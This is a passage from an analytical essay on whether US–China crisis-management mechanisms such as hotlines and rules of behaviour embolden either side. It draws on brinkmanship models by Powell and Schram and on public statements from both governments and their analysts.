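A bargain might also be possible in this example. If the two sides lowered the danger of each operation to 0.1 per cent and agreed to keep operations at two, total risk would fall to 0.2 per cent and the rival would face no extra provocation. The government running the operations would gain, with its payoff rising from 2 to 16, but it would prefer the mechanism without the limit, which would give it 40.5. The disagreement between Washington and Beijing over what their crisis talks should cover is similar in structure.

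### What the model leaves out

In the model, the benefit of an operation does not depend on its danger. But Schelling's boat-rocker gets his way because the boat might tip over, so a hotline would reduce his benefit along with his danger. A rival that is also less afraid of war could reduce the benefit too, because it may shadow patrols more closely or refuse concessions it would once have made. If for either reason the benefit of each operation fell from 10 to 6 when the danger fell to 0.5 per cent, the government would run one operation instead of five. Total risk would then be 0.5 per cent, less than a third of what it was before the mechanism. But the rival might also respond with provocative operations of its own. If both sides ran five operations, each with a 0.5 per cent risk, total risk would be about 5 per cent.

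The model also assumes that the government knows how dangerous its operations are. If it believes that a hotline has reduced the danger of each operation to 0.1 per cent when the true figure is still 0.8 per cent, it will run nine operations at a total risk of about 7 per cent, far higher than in any row of the table. The opposite mistake is much safer, because a government that believes the danger is still 0.8 per cent when it has fallen to 0.1 per cent will run only two operations, at a total risk of 0.2 per cent.

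Finally, governments do not choose every dangerous encounter. Fishing boats stray, aircraft get lost and crews on routine passages meet by chance. Suppose that four such encounters happen each year whatever governments decide, and that each is as dangerous as a deliberate operation. Before the mechanism is introduced, there are six dangerous events a year and a total risk of 4.8 per cent. If the mechanism cuts the risk per event to 0.5 per cent, there are nine events and a total risk of 4.5 per cent. If it cuts the risk per event to 0.1 per cent, there are thirteen events and a total risk of 1.3 per cent. The modest improvement that raised total risk in the original model now lowers it slightly. The objection therefore weakens as unplanned encounters account for more of the danger.

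### Published models of brinkmanship

The closest published result to the middle row of the table concerns missile defence. Powell asked in 2003 what would happen if the United States could shoot down some of the missiles of a small nuclear power, which he called a rogue state. He concluded that unless the defence was extremely effective, it would probably raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States and the risk that a weapon would get through. The United States would press its interests harder in a crisis because it was better protected, not because it overrated its defences.

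Missile defence, unlike a hotline, protects only one side, and it reduces the damage from a catastrophe more than the chance that a crisis gets out of hand. In the small model, this means lowering L instead of r. If a defence halved L to 500 while r stayed at 0.8 per cent, the government would run six operations instead of two, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 1.6 to 4.8 per cent. In this model, lowering L always raises the chance of catastrophe so long as the government runs any operations, while lowering r can reduce it. Powell's finding is therefore good evidence that the objection's logic is sound, but that logic probably applies less to hotlines than the finding suggests.

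Powell's model also includes a rival and describes the choice between pressing on and backing down in terms of resolve, the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that a state will run to prevail. If both sides know which of them is more resolute, the less resolute side never escalates, because it would have to back down eventually and may as well do so before creating any danger. Brinkmanship crises occur only when the balance of resolve is uncertain and each side hopes the other will quit first.

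This definition suggests that a hotline could also leave the danger unchanged. Suppose a government will accept a risk of up to 2 per cent in a crisis and a hotline halves the danger of each step. The government can then take twice as many steps before it reaches its limit, and the danger at that point is the same as before. But a hotline could help the two sides find out which is more resolute, and that could end the crisis sooner or prevent it.

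Military strength plays little part in the 2003 model, but in Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), using more force improves a state's chance of winning and raises the risk of nuclear escalation. Powell finds that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. He also derives a version of the stability–instability paradox. According to Schram's summary in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), states always respond to a greater danger of nuclear escalation with more restraint, as India and Pakistan did in the Kargil War of 1999. Making escalation less likely would therefore reduce that restraint.

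Schram's own model gives a less uniform answer. A defender first decides how heavily to arm, a challenger then decides whether to make a challenge, and the defender either gives way or fights. If they fight, the war can end through a conventional victory or, by accident, in a nuclear exchange. The chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange is

n / (n + α/(p(1 − p)))

where n measures how prone the two sides are to accidental nuclear escalation, α measures how quickly conventional wars tend to end, and p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war. An even contest is the most dangerous because it lasts longest. If n is 0.03 and α is 1, for example, an even war has about a 0.7 per cent chance of going nuclear, while a war that the defender has a 90 per cent chance of winning has about a 0.3 per cent chance.

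Fear of escalation can give a state a reason to use overwhelming force. Schram's example is the Hungarian Revolution of 1956. Soviet leaders thought the crisis might lead to a confrontation with the West, and Moscow sent in 30,000 troops, surrounded Budapest and defeated the revolutionaries in about eight days. If this explanation is right, a lower danger of escalation might sometimes produce a slower and more restrained use of force, the reverse of what the paradox predicts.

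Schram finds that wars become rarer as n rises. A hotline that made accidental escalation less likely would lower n, so wars should become more common, as the moral hazard objection implies. But when n is zero, no war can go nuclear, however many wars there are. The total nuclear danger can therefore rise at first as n falls, but it must eventually fall to zero. The hump in the small model follows the same general pattern.

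Lowering n can make challenges, as opposed to wars, more or less common. When both sides place a high value on what they are disputing, as NATO and the Soviet Union did with West Germany, the defender is willing to fight and the challenger holds back mainly out of fear. Lowering n then weakens deterrence unless the defender arms more heavily. When both sides care less, the defender's willingness to fight is in doubt, and a challenger can exploit the defender's fear of escalation. Lowering n makes the defender more willing to resist, which makes deterrence easier, so a crisis mechanism could reduce provocation in these disputes. Schram finds the effect harder to predict when one side cares much more than the other, which may well be true of some disputes between Washington and Beijing.

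In Schram's model, the nuclear danger begins only once the two sides are fighting, so Schram excludes the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the danger arose before any war had started. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models that crisis as a dynamic game in which each side can respond to the other. Patrols and interceptions near China resemble the Cuban case, since a collision could create danger before either government had decided to fight.

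## The Chinese argument that hotlines embolden the United States

In the seat-belt comparison, the United States is a reckless driver and a hotline is the seat belt that lets the driver go faster. Most of the evidence that Chinese leaders reason this way comes from Americans who study or have dealt with them. In public, Chinese officials usually object simply to the American patrols themselves.

### Where the comparison comes from

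Freeman and McFarland put "seatbelts for speeders" in quotation marks without saying who coined it, and they attribute the reasoning behind it to experts on Chinese policy. The seatbelt image goes back at least to July 2023, when Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used it at the Aspen Security Forum. According to The Diplomat's *Why Beijing Isn’t Interested in Setting Guardrails for China-US Competition*, Sullivan said China seemed to think that relations would be more secure "unbuckled" and without guardrails, a loose term for crisis-management mechanisms and other limits on competition. On this evidence, the comparison comes from American accounts of Chinese thinking. A Chinese official may have used it in a private meeting, but neither source names one.

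If relations are safer without a seat belt, then presumably both drivers take more care when unbuckled. But in Freeman and McFarland's version, only the American driver is speeding, and the belt helps him do it.

Other American accounts describe the same Chinese view. Kurt Campbell coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House and later became deputy secretary of state. In *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), he writes that Beijing sees a code of conduct for military encounters as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" that would let Washington continue its freedom-of-navigation operations, knowing it had a way out of a crisis. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reported that Chinese leaders suspect Americans of wanting a hotline to talk their way out of the consequences of their own provocations. The Pacific Forum, a research institute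 in Hawaii, wrote in 2022 that China's military sees proposals for new channels as an excuse for provocative activity near waters China claims.

The number of Americans who report the same view is some evidence, but their reports are not independent. Sullivan and Campbell worked in the same White House and probably heard from many of the same Chinese officials, and think-tank analysts talk to people like them.

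International Crisis Group reports a Chinese concern that overly clear commitments on avoiding collisions could encourage American operators to be less restrained. Its report relies on a September 2021 interview with one Chinese expert, which is the nearest thing to a first-hand Chinese source. It does not name any of its Chinese interviewees, most of whom worked, or had worked, for government or military think tanks. The expert may well have known what officials thought, but one anonymous interview is weak evidence for a claim about a government.

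### What Chinese officials have said in public

Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, used a similar image in March 2023, four months before Sullivan spoke. He warned that if the United States did not brake and kept speeding down the wrong path, no guardrails could stop it from going off the road. He did not claim that guardrails would make it go faster. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, collected American reactions, including one from Stephen Roach of Yale Law School's China centre. Roach partly agreed with Qin, saying that guardrails without some restored trust were "a recipe for failure", but he thought small steps, such as reopening consulates, might eventually lead both sides to accept guardrails.

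Tan Kefei, a defence ministry spokesman, made a different complaint in 2021. Haenle (2021) reports in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren’t Talking Much Anymore* that Tan said Washington "should not claim that it wants to set up a hotline" while it was adding forces in the region. Tan was accusing Washington of hypocrisy, not claiming that a hotline would cause more deployments.

In June 2023, at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore, then defence minister Li Shangfu answered questions about dangerous encounters by saying that foreign warships and aircraft should stay away from Chinese waters and airspace. A Chinese analyst had made the same point to International Crisis Group, saying, "Don't come, and then it will be safe". Liu Pengyu, the spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, denied that communication was a problem. In South China Morning Post's *Unanswered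 phones, missed signals*, he said the two countries had "smooth communication channels" and that American military activity was the threat to regional peace.

All four men could have said these things without believing that hotlines embolden anyone. If American patrols are the whole source of danger, a mechanism that leaves them in place doesn't address that danger, whether or not it makes Americans less nervous. But the four men's failure to mention that hotlines might embolden the United States is only weak evidence that Beijing doesn't believe it, because an official who said publicly that China leaves the telephone unanswered to keep Americans nervous would be admitting to brinkmanship.

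### Which complaints are about moral hazard

Accounts of Chinese thinking tend to conflate several complaints. The emboldenment complaint is a claim about what the United States would do differently if it had a mechanism such as a hotline. It would not apply if the United States ran exactly the same operations with or without one, but other complaints still would.

One objection that survives is that talks about operational safety legitimize American operations. Haenle, who handled China policy in the White House under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, spoke to Chinese security experts in May and June 2021 and found that some had come to see the talks this way. Part of the background is a legal dispute over the exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a country's coast. China and about two dozen other countries claim a right to regulate foreign military activity there,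 which the United States and most others deny. Agreeing to rules for intercepting reconnaissance flights in the zone could look like a Chinese retreat from that claim.

That legal concern may be fading. International Crisis Group reports that Chinese experts increasingly object to American activity in the zone on political and security grounds, as China's own forces operate more in other countries' zones. The experts also point out that Chinese law does not explicitly forbid foreign military activity there. Signing an agreement could still suggest that Beijing accepts the flights politically, but it would concede less of a legal principle.

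The complaint about unequal benefit also persists. Chinese experts told International Crisis Group that the mechanisms "provide safety" for American operations near China, while Chinese forces seldom operate near the United States. The Cold War arrangements that Washington takes as its model were more even. American and Soviet forces met all over the world, whereas most or all of the worrying US–China encounters happen very close to China or to areas it claims, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Nelson Wong, the vice-president of a Shanghai think tank, makes a similar contrast in *Вопрос не в том, неизбежна ли война*, an article published in Russian after the May 2026 summit, between American forces that operate worldwide and a Chinese posture that he calls regional and defensive. He also complains that Washington demands transparency from China while remaining opaque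 itself.

A rule can treat both sides equally and still mostly benefit the side that uses it more. This imbalance gives Beijing a reason to concede less for such a rule, or to ask for something in return. The imbalance should shrink if Chinese ships and aircraft begin to operate regularly near American territory, since their crews would then need the same protection.

Some Chinese strategists also value uncertainty as a deterrent. Haenle found that some of the scholars thought military contact was counterproductive insofar as it reduced uncertainty, because the PLA was trying to deter American forces in the region. Campbell wrote in Foreign Affairs that China hopes vagueness about deployments and doctrine will make American crews anxious about operating nearby. Close intercepts can have the same effect. In October 2023, a Chinese fighter flew within ten feet of an American B-52 bomber at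 night over the South China Sea.

If a hotline would make Americans bolder by reducing their fear, then withholding it should keep them cautious, so anyone who accepts one claim has good reason to accept the other. The seat-belt comparison presents China as a cautious neighbour worried about a speeding driver, but a government that uses uncertainty as a deterrent is deliberately keeping encounters dangerous. That includes danger to its own pilots, one of whom was the only person killed in the 2001 collision.

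The translated Chinese texts support this second picture better than the first. *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, by Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow, discusses four of them. In a 2018 article, Chen Xiancai of Xiamen University writes that "crisis escalation is often the only way to effectively resolve a conflict". Zhang Tuosheng, a security scholar at Peking University, wrote in 2011 about the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when China tested missiles about 56 km off Taiwan's two main commercial ports. Both scholars consider that crisis an example of successful crisis management. Zhang calls the method "fighting without breaking", which means pressing a rival hard without starting a war.

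International Crisis Group's interviews with current and former American officials suggest that they, too, sometimes see a crisis as a chance to advance the American agenda. But Washington wants mechanisms to control the danger while it does so, whereas the weaker side in a local dispute may find the danger itself more useful.

The Diplomat extends the emboldenment argument beyond the military, arguing that Beijing would see guardrails as letting Washington add sanctions without fear of conflict. The article cites no Chinese source for this, so it is best read as an outsider's inference. The claim also assumes that fear of war limits American sanctions, which seems doubtful. Washington introduced its broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, even though Beijing had called off three military dialogues two months earlier over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

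### How the argument fares on the four premises

A crisis mechanism can embolden Washington only if fear of an uncontrolled crisis would otherwise restrain it. Chinese behaviour has alarmed American officials. Ely Ratner, the assistant defence secretary responsible for the region, told senators in February 2023 that the difficulty of reaching the PLA in a crisis was "really dangerous", but he described generals who were responding by trying to open more lines. Zhang thought the missile tests of the 1995–96 crisis had taught Washington to respect Chinese sensitivity about Taiwan. According to Campbell, the crisis also persuaded both American parties that Washington needed communication protocols with Beijing, and before it ended the United States had sent two aircraft carriers towards Taiwan.

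Fear could still restrain Americans in less visible ways, for example in how close a captain sails or how many escorts he takes. But International Crisis Group judged in 2022 that neither government considered the risk high enough to change its approach significantly. American operations had also increased in years when defence contacts were becoming rarer, so if fear was a restraint, something else outweighed it.

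The argument also requires the mechanisms to reduce whatever fear there is, and the hotlines have done this badly because Beijing often does not answer. The rules of behaviour are more likely to reduce fear, but they require little. Under the annex on air encounters, military aircraft should follow civil aviation safety procedures only as far as is practicable and compatible with their mission. A pilot could therefore reasonably expect the other side to know the signals, but not to keep its distance.

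Beijing may be keeping the mechanisms weak on purpose. If so, the argument is a prediction about a better mechanism than any the two countries have had, and their record with existing ones can neither confirm nor disprove it.

No Chinese statement quoted here identifies a patrol that Washington ordered, or ordered closer to China, because a mechanism existed. American officials say the operations are lawful and necessary to defend rights that would lapse if nobody used them. Officials may feel safer without admitting or knowing it, but the Chinese argument should still include at least one example of a mechanism making them bolder.

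Chinese critics of hotlines rarely argue that they add more danger than they remove. Campbell thinks senior Chinese leaders may be playing down, or even dismissing, the risk of an accidental war. Leaders who consider that risk small are unlikely to reject a hotline for fear of raising the overall risk. They would more plausibly object to losing leverage over American operations, so their objection is only loosely about the danger of war.

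### Other explanations for Chinese reluctance

Party control of the army is another possible explanation for China's reluctance to use hotlines. The PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party, and Campbell argues that the party sees confidence-building measures as a threat to its authority over decisions in a crisis. A general who could settle an incident by talking to an American general would have a power that the party reserves for itself. Freeman and McFarland add that lower-level officials who dealt directly with a foreign government could face accusations of foreign influence. Such officials have good reason not to answer a hotline call, whatever they think of American patrols.

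Slow decisions would have much the same effect. David Sedney, who negotiated the Defense Telephone Link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings. When Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to call back once their leaders were ready, but did not. His account suggests that test calls are a poor guide to how the line would work in a crisis, because they show only that someone will answer. The Quincy Institute manual lists further obstacles on the Chinese side, including fragmented intelligence channels and a reluctance to pass bad news upwards. It also warns that American leaders may misread a delay.

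Campbell's essay gives most weight to suspicion of American motives. In the 1990s, when American forces were far superior, Chinese strategists thought confidence-building measures were meant to constrain or monitor China, and Beijing still fears that an agreement would formalize its military inferiority. American efforts at openness sometimes made matters worse. After the US Army showed Chinese visitors its tank training at Fort Hood in Texas, one visiting officer described the demonstration as threatening. Beijing also disliked the Soviet precedent because copying it would have implied that China was the same kind of enemy as the Soviet Union.

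Freeman and McFarland cite two Chinese scholars who make related arguments. Hu Bo of Peking University says the imbalance of power leaves China less free than the United States to be open when negotiating crisis mechanisms. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says Beijing values secrecy and puts building its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. A country with a smaller nuclear force may want its rival to be unsure how much of that force would survive an attack. That reason for secrecy has little to do with whether American destroyers take more risks.

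Chinese writing most clearly supports the idea that Beijing suspends military talks as a protest. In a 2019 Chinese-language article, the retired PLA general Yao Yunzhu described cancelled meetings as "a low-cost but highly indicative policy tool", according to International Crisis Group. After Washington sanctioned the PLA's procurement arm and its head, Li Shangfu, in 2018 for buying Russian weapons, Beijing called off a meeting between the two countries' joint staffs. Li was still under sanctions when he became defence minister in 2023, and Beijing refused to let him meet the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

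Washington also breaks off contact in protest. It suspended military contacts after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989 and cancelled a visit to Beijing by Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, over the balloon in February 2023. Disputes about rank have also impeded talks. Haenle recounts that Austin tried three times in 2021 to arrange talks with Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. Chinese media complained that protocol required him to approach the defence minister instead.

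### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of silence.

| Explanation | What Beijing should avoid | When it should become more willing |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of emboldening a rival | Dependable lines and precise rules with any state whose forces operate where China does not want them | When that state cuts back its operations |
| Party control and slow decisions | Quick, substantive answers to anyone | Once the leadership has settled its position |
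| Fear of fixing inferiority | Detailed or binding agreements with a stronger military | When China thinks it has caught up |
| Protest | Contact with a government that has offended it | When relations improve |

Beijing agreed to a hotline with Manila but has repeatedly avoided using it, even when a call might have prevented escalation, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*. Fear of locking in China's military inferiority cannot explain this, because Chinese forces are much stronger than the Philippines'. The other explanations still fit: Manila contests Chinese claims at sea and is allied with Washington, so Beijing might not want to embolden it, might be protesting, or might simply be slow.

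The Jamestown Foundation adds that Beijing does not respond this way to every government. If it answers some promptly, party control and slow decisions can't be the whole explanation either, since every caller reaches the same political system.

Vietnam would be an even better test of whether politics or bureaucracy keeps China from answering its hotlines. Like the Philippines, it has a hotline with Beijing and disputes Chinese claims in the South China Sea, but it has a communist government and is not an American ally. Investigators could compare how quickly China answers each country after a clash at sea. If Hanoi gets an answer within hours and Manila gets none, the obstacle is political, while similar delays for both would point to the bureaucracy. China's acceptance of a hotline is much weaker evidence, because it has also accepted several with Washington.

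Even then, it would be hard to tell whether China was acting out of concern about emboldenment or in protest. China might answer Vietnam because it thinks a hotline would not embolden Hanoi, or because the two parties are on better terms.

In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS Impeccable, a surveillance ship, in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the US Navy's chief of operations, told Fortune that no one answered the telephone and that the two sides talked about 24 hours later. Haenle, who was on the National Security Council staff at the time, says direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped to resolve the incident. Slow decision-making would explain a reply that came a day late but still helped.

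China's refusal to talk during the balloon incident looks more deliberate. Austin called within hours after the US shot down the balloon in February 2023, and the Chinese defence ministry said it had refused the call because Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". This is most consistent with protest. Hu Bo had argued in a Chinese-language article in 2021 that putting the rules of behaviour into practice needed a "positive political atmosphere", so the ministry did not invent its reason for the occasion. But it gave that reason five days after the call, and officials may have been slow to decide and found the justification later.

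Protest alone can't explain China's behaviour in the autumn of 2020. Relations were very bad, each country had just closed one of the other's consulates, and the party controlled the army as firmly as it did in 2023. Yet Chinese officials took American calls about a rumoured attack in the South China Sea, and a Chinese defence spokesman then said publicly that the United States had no intention of creating a military crisis. Freeman and McFarland suggest that Beijing welcomed the call because it thought an attack might be imminent. The call relieved only a Chinese fear, so welcoming it is consistent with a fear of emboldening Washington, but it is equally consistent with ordinary self-interest.

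The thaw of 2026 fits an explanation based on the state of relations. Robson (2026) reported in July that senior defence officials on both sides were signalling a new effort to communicate. The Department of War published a speech at the Chinese embassy in which an American official spoke of repairing "a once-broken mil-to-mil channel". China's political system had not changed. Its forces had grown stronger, which gives some support to Campbell's explanation, but they had been growing stronger for decades while, by his account, Beijing became less forthcoming.

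Protest and slow decisions therefore explain most of the unanswered calls. Fear of emboldening Washington more plausibly explains why Beijing would keep the rules vague. Protest should end when relations improve, but a government with that fear would resist precise rules even then. The memorandum on crisis communication that China proposed in 2026 could be a test. If Beijing accepted short deadlines for answering calls and exact distances for intercepts, with no limit on American patrols, it would be hard to argue that China greatly feared emboldening Washington.

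### Chinese supporters of crisis management

Many Chinese experts want more of these mechanisms. Haenle reports that Yang Yi, a former head of the Institute of Strategic Studies at China's National Defense University, argued for resuming high-level military exchanges to "enhance trust and dispel doubts between the two armies". Another Chinese scholar called the existing US–China measures rudimentary compared with those of the Cold War. These experts seem more worried that the mechanisms are too weak than that they make Americans reckless.

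Zhang Tuosheng is the best-known Chinese advocate of crisis management. The title of his 2021 article called stronger crisis management the top priority in China's security relations with the United States and Japan. He proposed more channels, rules and confidence-building measures, and wanted senior leaders to agree on basic principles of crisis management. Ten years earlier, he had praised the missile tests of 1995–96. The two positions are compatible, because someone who wants to press a rival without starting a war has good reason to want a way to stop. Zhang's support for hotlines may even be slight evidence for the American worry that such mechanisms could embolden Beijing.

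Wang Jisi of Peking University has gone further in stressing the danger of accident. In early 2026, he and the American scholar David Lampton argued in Foreign Affairs that accidental war had replaced deliberate conflict as the greatest risk, according to Sinica Podcast's *Edge of Ruin*. Their essay calls for restored communication and military dialogue as guardrails, according to a summary in a Taiwanese newspaper, *美中被「敵對框架」鎖死 《外交事務》警告* (陳, 2026). Wong, who complains about the imbalance between the two militaries, also favours "balanced" crisis mechanisms and lists the breakdown of crisis communication among the conditions that lead to war.

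None of this proves that the government agrees. Wuthnow, an analyst at the US National Defense University, doubts that civilian scholars reflect the views of senior PLA officers, and notes that few members of the Central Military Commission appointed in October 2022 had dealt with Americans. Cho replies in effect that the articles passed censorship, so the party tolerates the idea even if it has not adopted it. Support also extends beyond civilians. Yang taught at a military university, and Campbell reports that some PLA officers have argued for greater transparency with American forces.

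If Zhang's articles are weak evidence of official policy, so is the remark about unrestrained American operators, which came from one anonymous expert who opposes hotlines. The scholars who favor hotlines write under their own names, and they have an answer to the emboldenment argument, although they don't present it as one. According to Wuthnow, they fear that a conflict arising from an accident or miscalculation would gravely damage China's development. On that view, keeping Americans nervous also puts China at risk, and the risk may be too great even if the tactic works.

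### Safety talks that cover the patrols

As a condition for discussing safety at sea, Chinese officials have long insisted that the talks also cover the operations that bring the ships together. Americans have wanted to limit the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement to technical matters. In 2005 the two sides set up a separate dialogue for policy disputes, which became the Defense Policy Coordination Talks a year later. But International Crisis Group found that the quarrel over the agenda still took up much of the maritime meetings.

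In December 2020 it prevented a meeting. The American commander in the region said the Chinese absence was further proof that China did not honour its agreements. A Chinese analyst blamed American arrogance, saying Washington had refused every Chinese request beforehand. The meeting took place a year later. China's defence ministry said afterwards that the safety of ships and aircraft was "indivisible from national security" and that American military activity was the root cause of the problem. By May 2026 the two sides were reviewing how well the rules of behaviour had worked, according to a PLA statement in China Daily (2026).

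Washington tends to treat the Chinese condition as obstruction, which it sometimes is, but the condition would also be a sensible response to emboldenment. This is because it resembles the bargain in the small model, which made operations safer and limited their number.

The size of the limit China sought on US patrols would indicate something about its motives. If it worried only about emboldenment, a cap at the present level should satisfy it, because the new rules could not then lead to extra patrols, whereas if it objected to the patrols themselves, it would ask for deep cuts with or without new rules. The demand "Don't come, and then it will be safe" is an objection to the patrols themselves. Washington would be reluctant to accept even a freeze, because it regards the patrols as lawful and a freeze would limit how often it could exercise its rights.

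## The American argument that mechanisms can embolden Beijing

In the American version of the objection, crisis mechanisms can embolden Beijing, mainly to take gray-zone actions against weaker neighbours, such as turning water cannon on their boats. Stokes and Cooper made this argument in September 2020, when many experts in Washington were calling for more dialogues and hotlines with China. Stokes had worked in the White House and the Senate, and Cooper at the Pentagon. They agreed that the United States and China needed to communicate better, but doubted that every new mechanism would make war less likely.

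### From selective cooperation to emboldenment

Stokes and Cooper begin by noting that by 2020 Beijing had agreed with Washington on hotlines, notifications and rules for encounters between their armed forces. It had resisted similar arrangements for the two countries' coast guards and for its maritime militia, a paramilitary force that works alongside the Chinese coast guard. It had also avoided agreements with nearly all its neighbours, particularly the weaker countries that dispute its claims in the South China Sea.

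Stokes and Cooper explain this pattern by how much control Beijing expects to have over escalation. A newspaper had reported that Beijing told its officers not to fire the first shot in a crisis with the United States. If the report is true, they reason, Chinese leaders probably feared being unable to stop a fight with American forces from growing. Against a weaker opponent, Chinese leaders expect to raise and lower the pressure as they please. The danger of a clash then gives them leverage, as it does Schelling's boat-rocker, so they have little reason to reduce it.

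Suppose a Chinese coastguard ship blocks a Philippine supply boat. The boat's crew can do little, but the United States is Manila's ally and might become involved. If a crisis mechanism makes Beijing more confident that American forces will not escalate, the coastguard can push harder. This is the stability–instability paradox at a lower level of conflict, where both sides avoid conventional war and gray-zone coercion therefore becomes safer.

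### What Beijing has signed with its neighbours

Beijing now has more arrangements with its neighbours than Stokes and Cooper's account suggests. The Jamestown Foundation lists a line between the Chinese and Japanese defence ministries, navy and coastguard lines with the Philippines and Vietnam, and at least six hotlines between Chinese and Indian units along their disputed border. Some of these are newer than the 2020 article. The Philippine line that failed in 2023 was seven months old at the time, and China agreed to the line with Vietnam's navy in 2024.

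But a signed agreement does not guarantee that a hotline will be answered. On 5 August 2023 the Chinese coastguard fired water cannon at boats taking supplies to a Philippine outpost, the BRP Sierra Madre. Philippine officials made frantic calls on the hotline and nobody answered, according to the US Institute of Peace article *Amid China Tensions, the Philippines Relies on Alliances and Rule of Law*. Another article from the institute, *How the Japan-China Hotline Can Help Stop Crisis from Turning into Conflict*, gives the Indian border lines as an example of hotlines with China that have worked. The Jamestown Foundation adds that they are the only Chinese hotlines that function without a 48-hour response window.

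This contrast supports Stokes and Cooper's argument. China has clashed with both countries, so bad relations alone cannot explain why it talks to one and ignores the other. India is much stronger, and a fight with it would be harder to control. But the Indian lines also connect battalions and brigades, and local commanders may find it easier to talk than officials in Beijing do.

Beijing may have another reason for keeping its coastguard out of military agreements. The Quincy Institute manual reports that Chinese officials regard "white hulls", meaning coastguard and militia vessels, as less provocative than the navy's "gray hulls". *Avoiding the Abyss*, an earlier Quincy Institute paper by Swaine, adds that they may see a warship threatening a white hull as highly escalatory, even if the warship belongs to a very weak country. By that standard, sending the coastguard instead of the navy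 is already a form of restraint. Americans tend to judge a ship by what it does, whoever owns it. After a collision, each side could therefore believe the other escalated first, which is a good reason to write rules for white hulls whatever Beijing's motive for resisting them. The idea has some Chinese support. Liu Mei, a scholar with state research funding, proposed a US–China coastguard hotline in 2021.

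### The "false hope" argument

In a Pacific Forum paper, *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer*, Morris and Marcrum (2022) argue that a new line would give "false hope" of settling disputes faster in a crisis. Morris was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and Marcrum was a US Army colonel. They write that while party leaders settle their position, Beijing uses the delay to assign blame and build up pressure. They quote a 2020 PLA text, *The Science of Military Strategy*, which advises officers to carefully design the channel, timing and extent of any information they release. It also recommends a small battle to prevent a larger escalation if deterrence fails.

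In Morris and Marcrum's account, the hotline gives Washington a false sense of security, while Beijing was willing to manipulate crises with or without it. If they are right, American officials can solve much of the problem by expecting less of the hotline. Lower expectations in Washington would not help if the hotline emboldened Beijing, whose confidence might be justified.

Even a hotline that Beijing often ignores could embolden it, because Beijing can choose not to answer American calls while being fairly sure that Americans will answer its own. The line could therefore offer Beijing a way out of a crisis even if it is useless to Washington. Stokes and Cooper mention that the PLA once used the Defense Telephone Link to request a call with the head of the US Navy after American operations in the South China Sea.

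### Later American views

Freeman and McFarland renewed the warning about false security in January 2026. Other recent critics come closer to the emboldenment argument, but they blame American caution rather than hotlines. Brookings (2026) argues that China believes it can use gray-zone tactics without serious consequences because the United States and Taiwan are averse to risk, and it recommends a lower threshold for responding. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, said in February 2026 that "we can't be too concerned about provocation", according to the Atlantic Council's *‘Don’t allow deception to become reality’ on Taiwan, says Congressman John Moolenaar*. He was arguing for firmness over Taiwan, which a supporter of hotlines could also accept.

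Others in Washington have defended military contact. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said on a visit to Beijing in 2025 that the two countries' ships and planes were coming "entirely too close to one another" and called for better talks about it, according to TRT World's *US lawmaker warns of military 'misunderstanding' risk with China*. In May 2026 Hegseth said that open military channels reduced the risk of miscalculation and that dialogue did not mean either side was capitulating, according to the Russian news site Mail.ru. He was answering a worry about looking weak, which a rival might exploit. The moral hazard objection is a separate worry that a rival will take more risks because a hotline has made crises safer.

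### How the argument fares on the four premises

Fear of American escalation does seem to restrain Beijing to some extent, as the reported order about the first shot and the use of water cannon where China could use guns both suggest. But this fear may be too weak for a hotline to matter much. *Combatting PRC Illegal, Coercive, Aggressive, and Deceptive Behavior in the Indo-Pacific* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says Chinese strategists treat the danger of an accident as acceptable friction. It cites a 2021 article in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* in which senior officials wrote that "struggle will inevitably bring risks". And if Brookings is right that American caution has already made gray-zone operations less risky for China, Beijing has less fear left for a mechanism to remove.

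The second premise is weaker. A hotline carries messages and does not commit Washington to anything, and Chinese leaders may not believe the reassurance they receive. *Avoiding the Abyss* describes a simulation in which American players moved an aircraft carrier away from a crisis to reduce tension. The Chinese players thought this was an escalation, because the carrier was now beyond the range of Chinese missiles while its aircraft could still reach the fight. To gain the confidence that Stokes and Cooper describe, Beijing would probably need an explicit American promise, or long experience of Washington calling before it acts.

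Stokes and Cooper do not identify a gray-zone operation that Beijing ordered because a mechanism existed, so the third premise has no more direct support here than in the Chinese version. The timing of recent events is weak evidence at best. China held its largest drills around Taiwan to date at the end of December 2025, according to *Trump's Taiwan Gamble*, less than two months after Hegseth announced the new military channels. But the Trump administration also announced an $11 billion arms sale to Taiwan that December, which is a more obvious reason for a Chinese show of force.

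The American version is stronger on the fourth premise, however. In the Chinese version, the extra American patrols would at least be safer because the mechanism covers them. In the American version, the mechanism covers encounters between the two militaries, but the extra risk-taking is between Chinese coastguard ships and Philippine boats. Those incidents could still start a larger war. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that Chinese pressure on third parties could ignite a crisis between Washington and Beijing.

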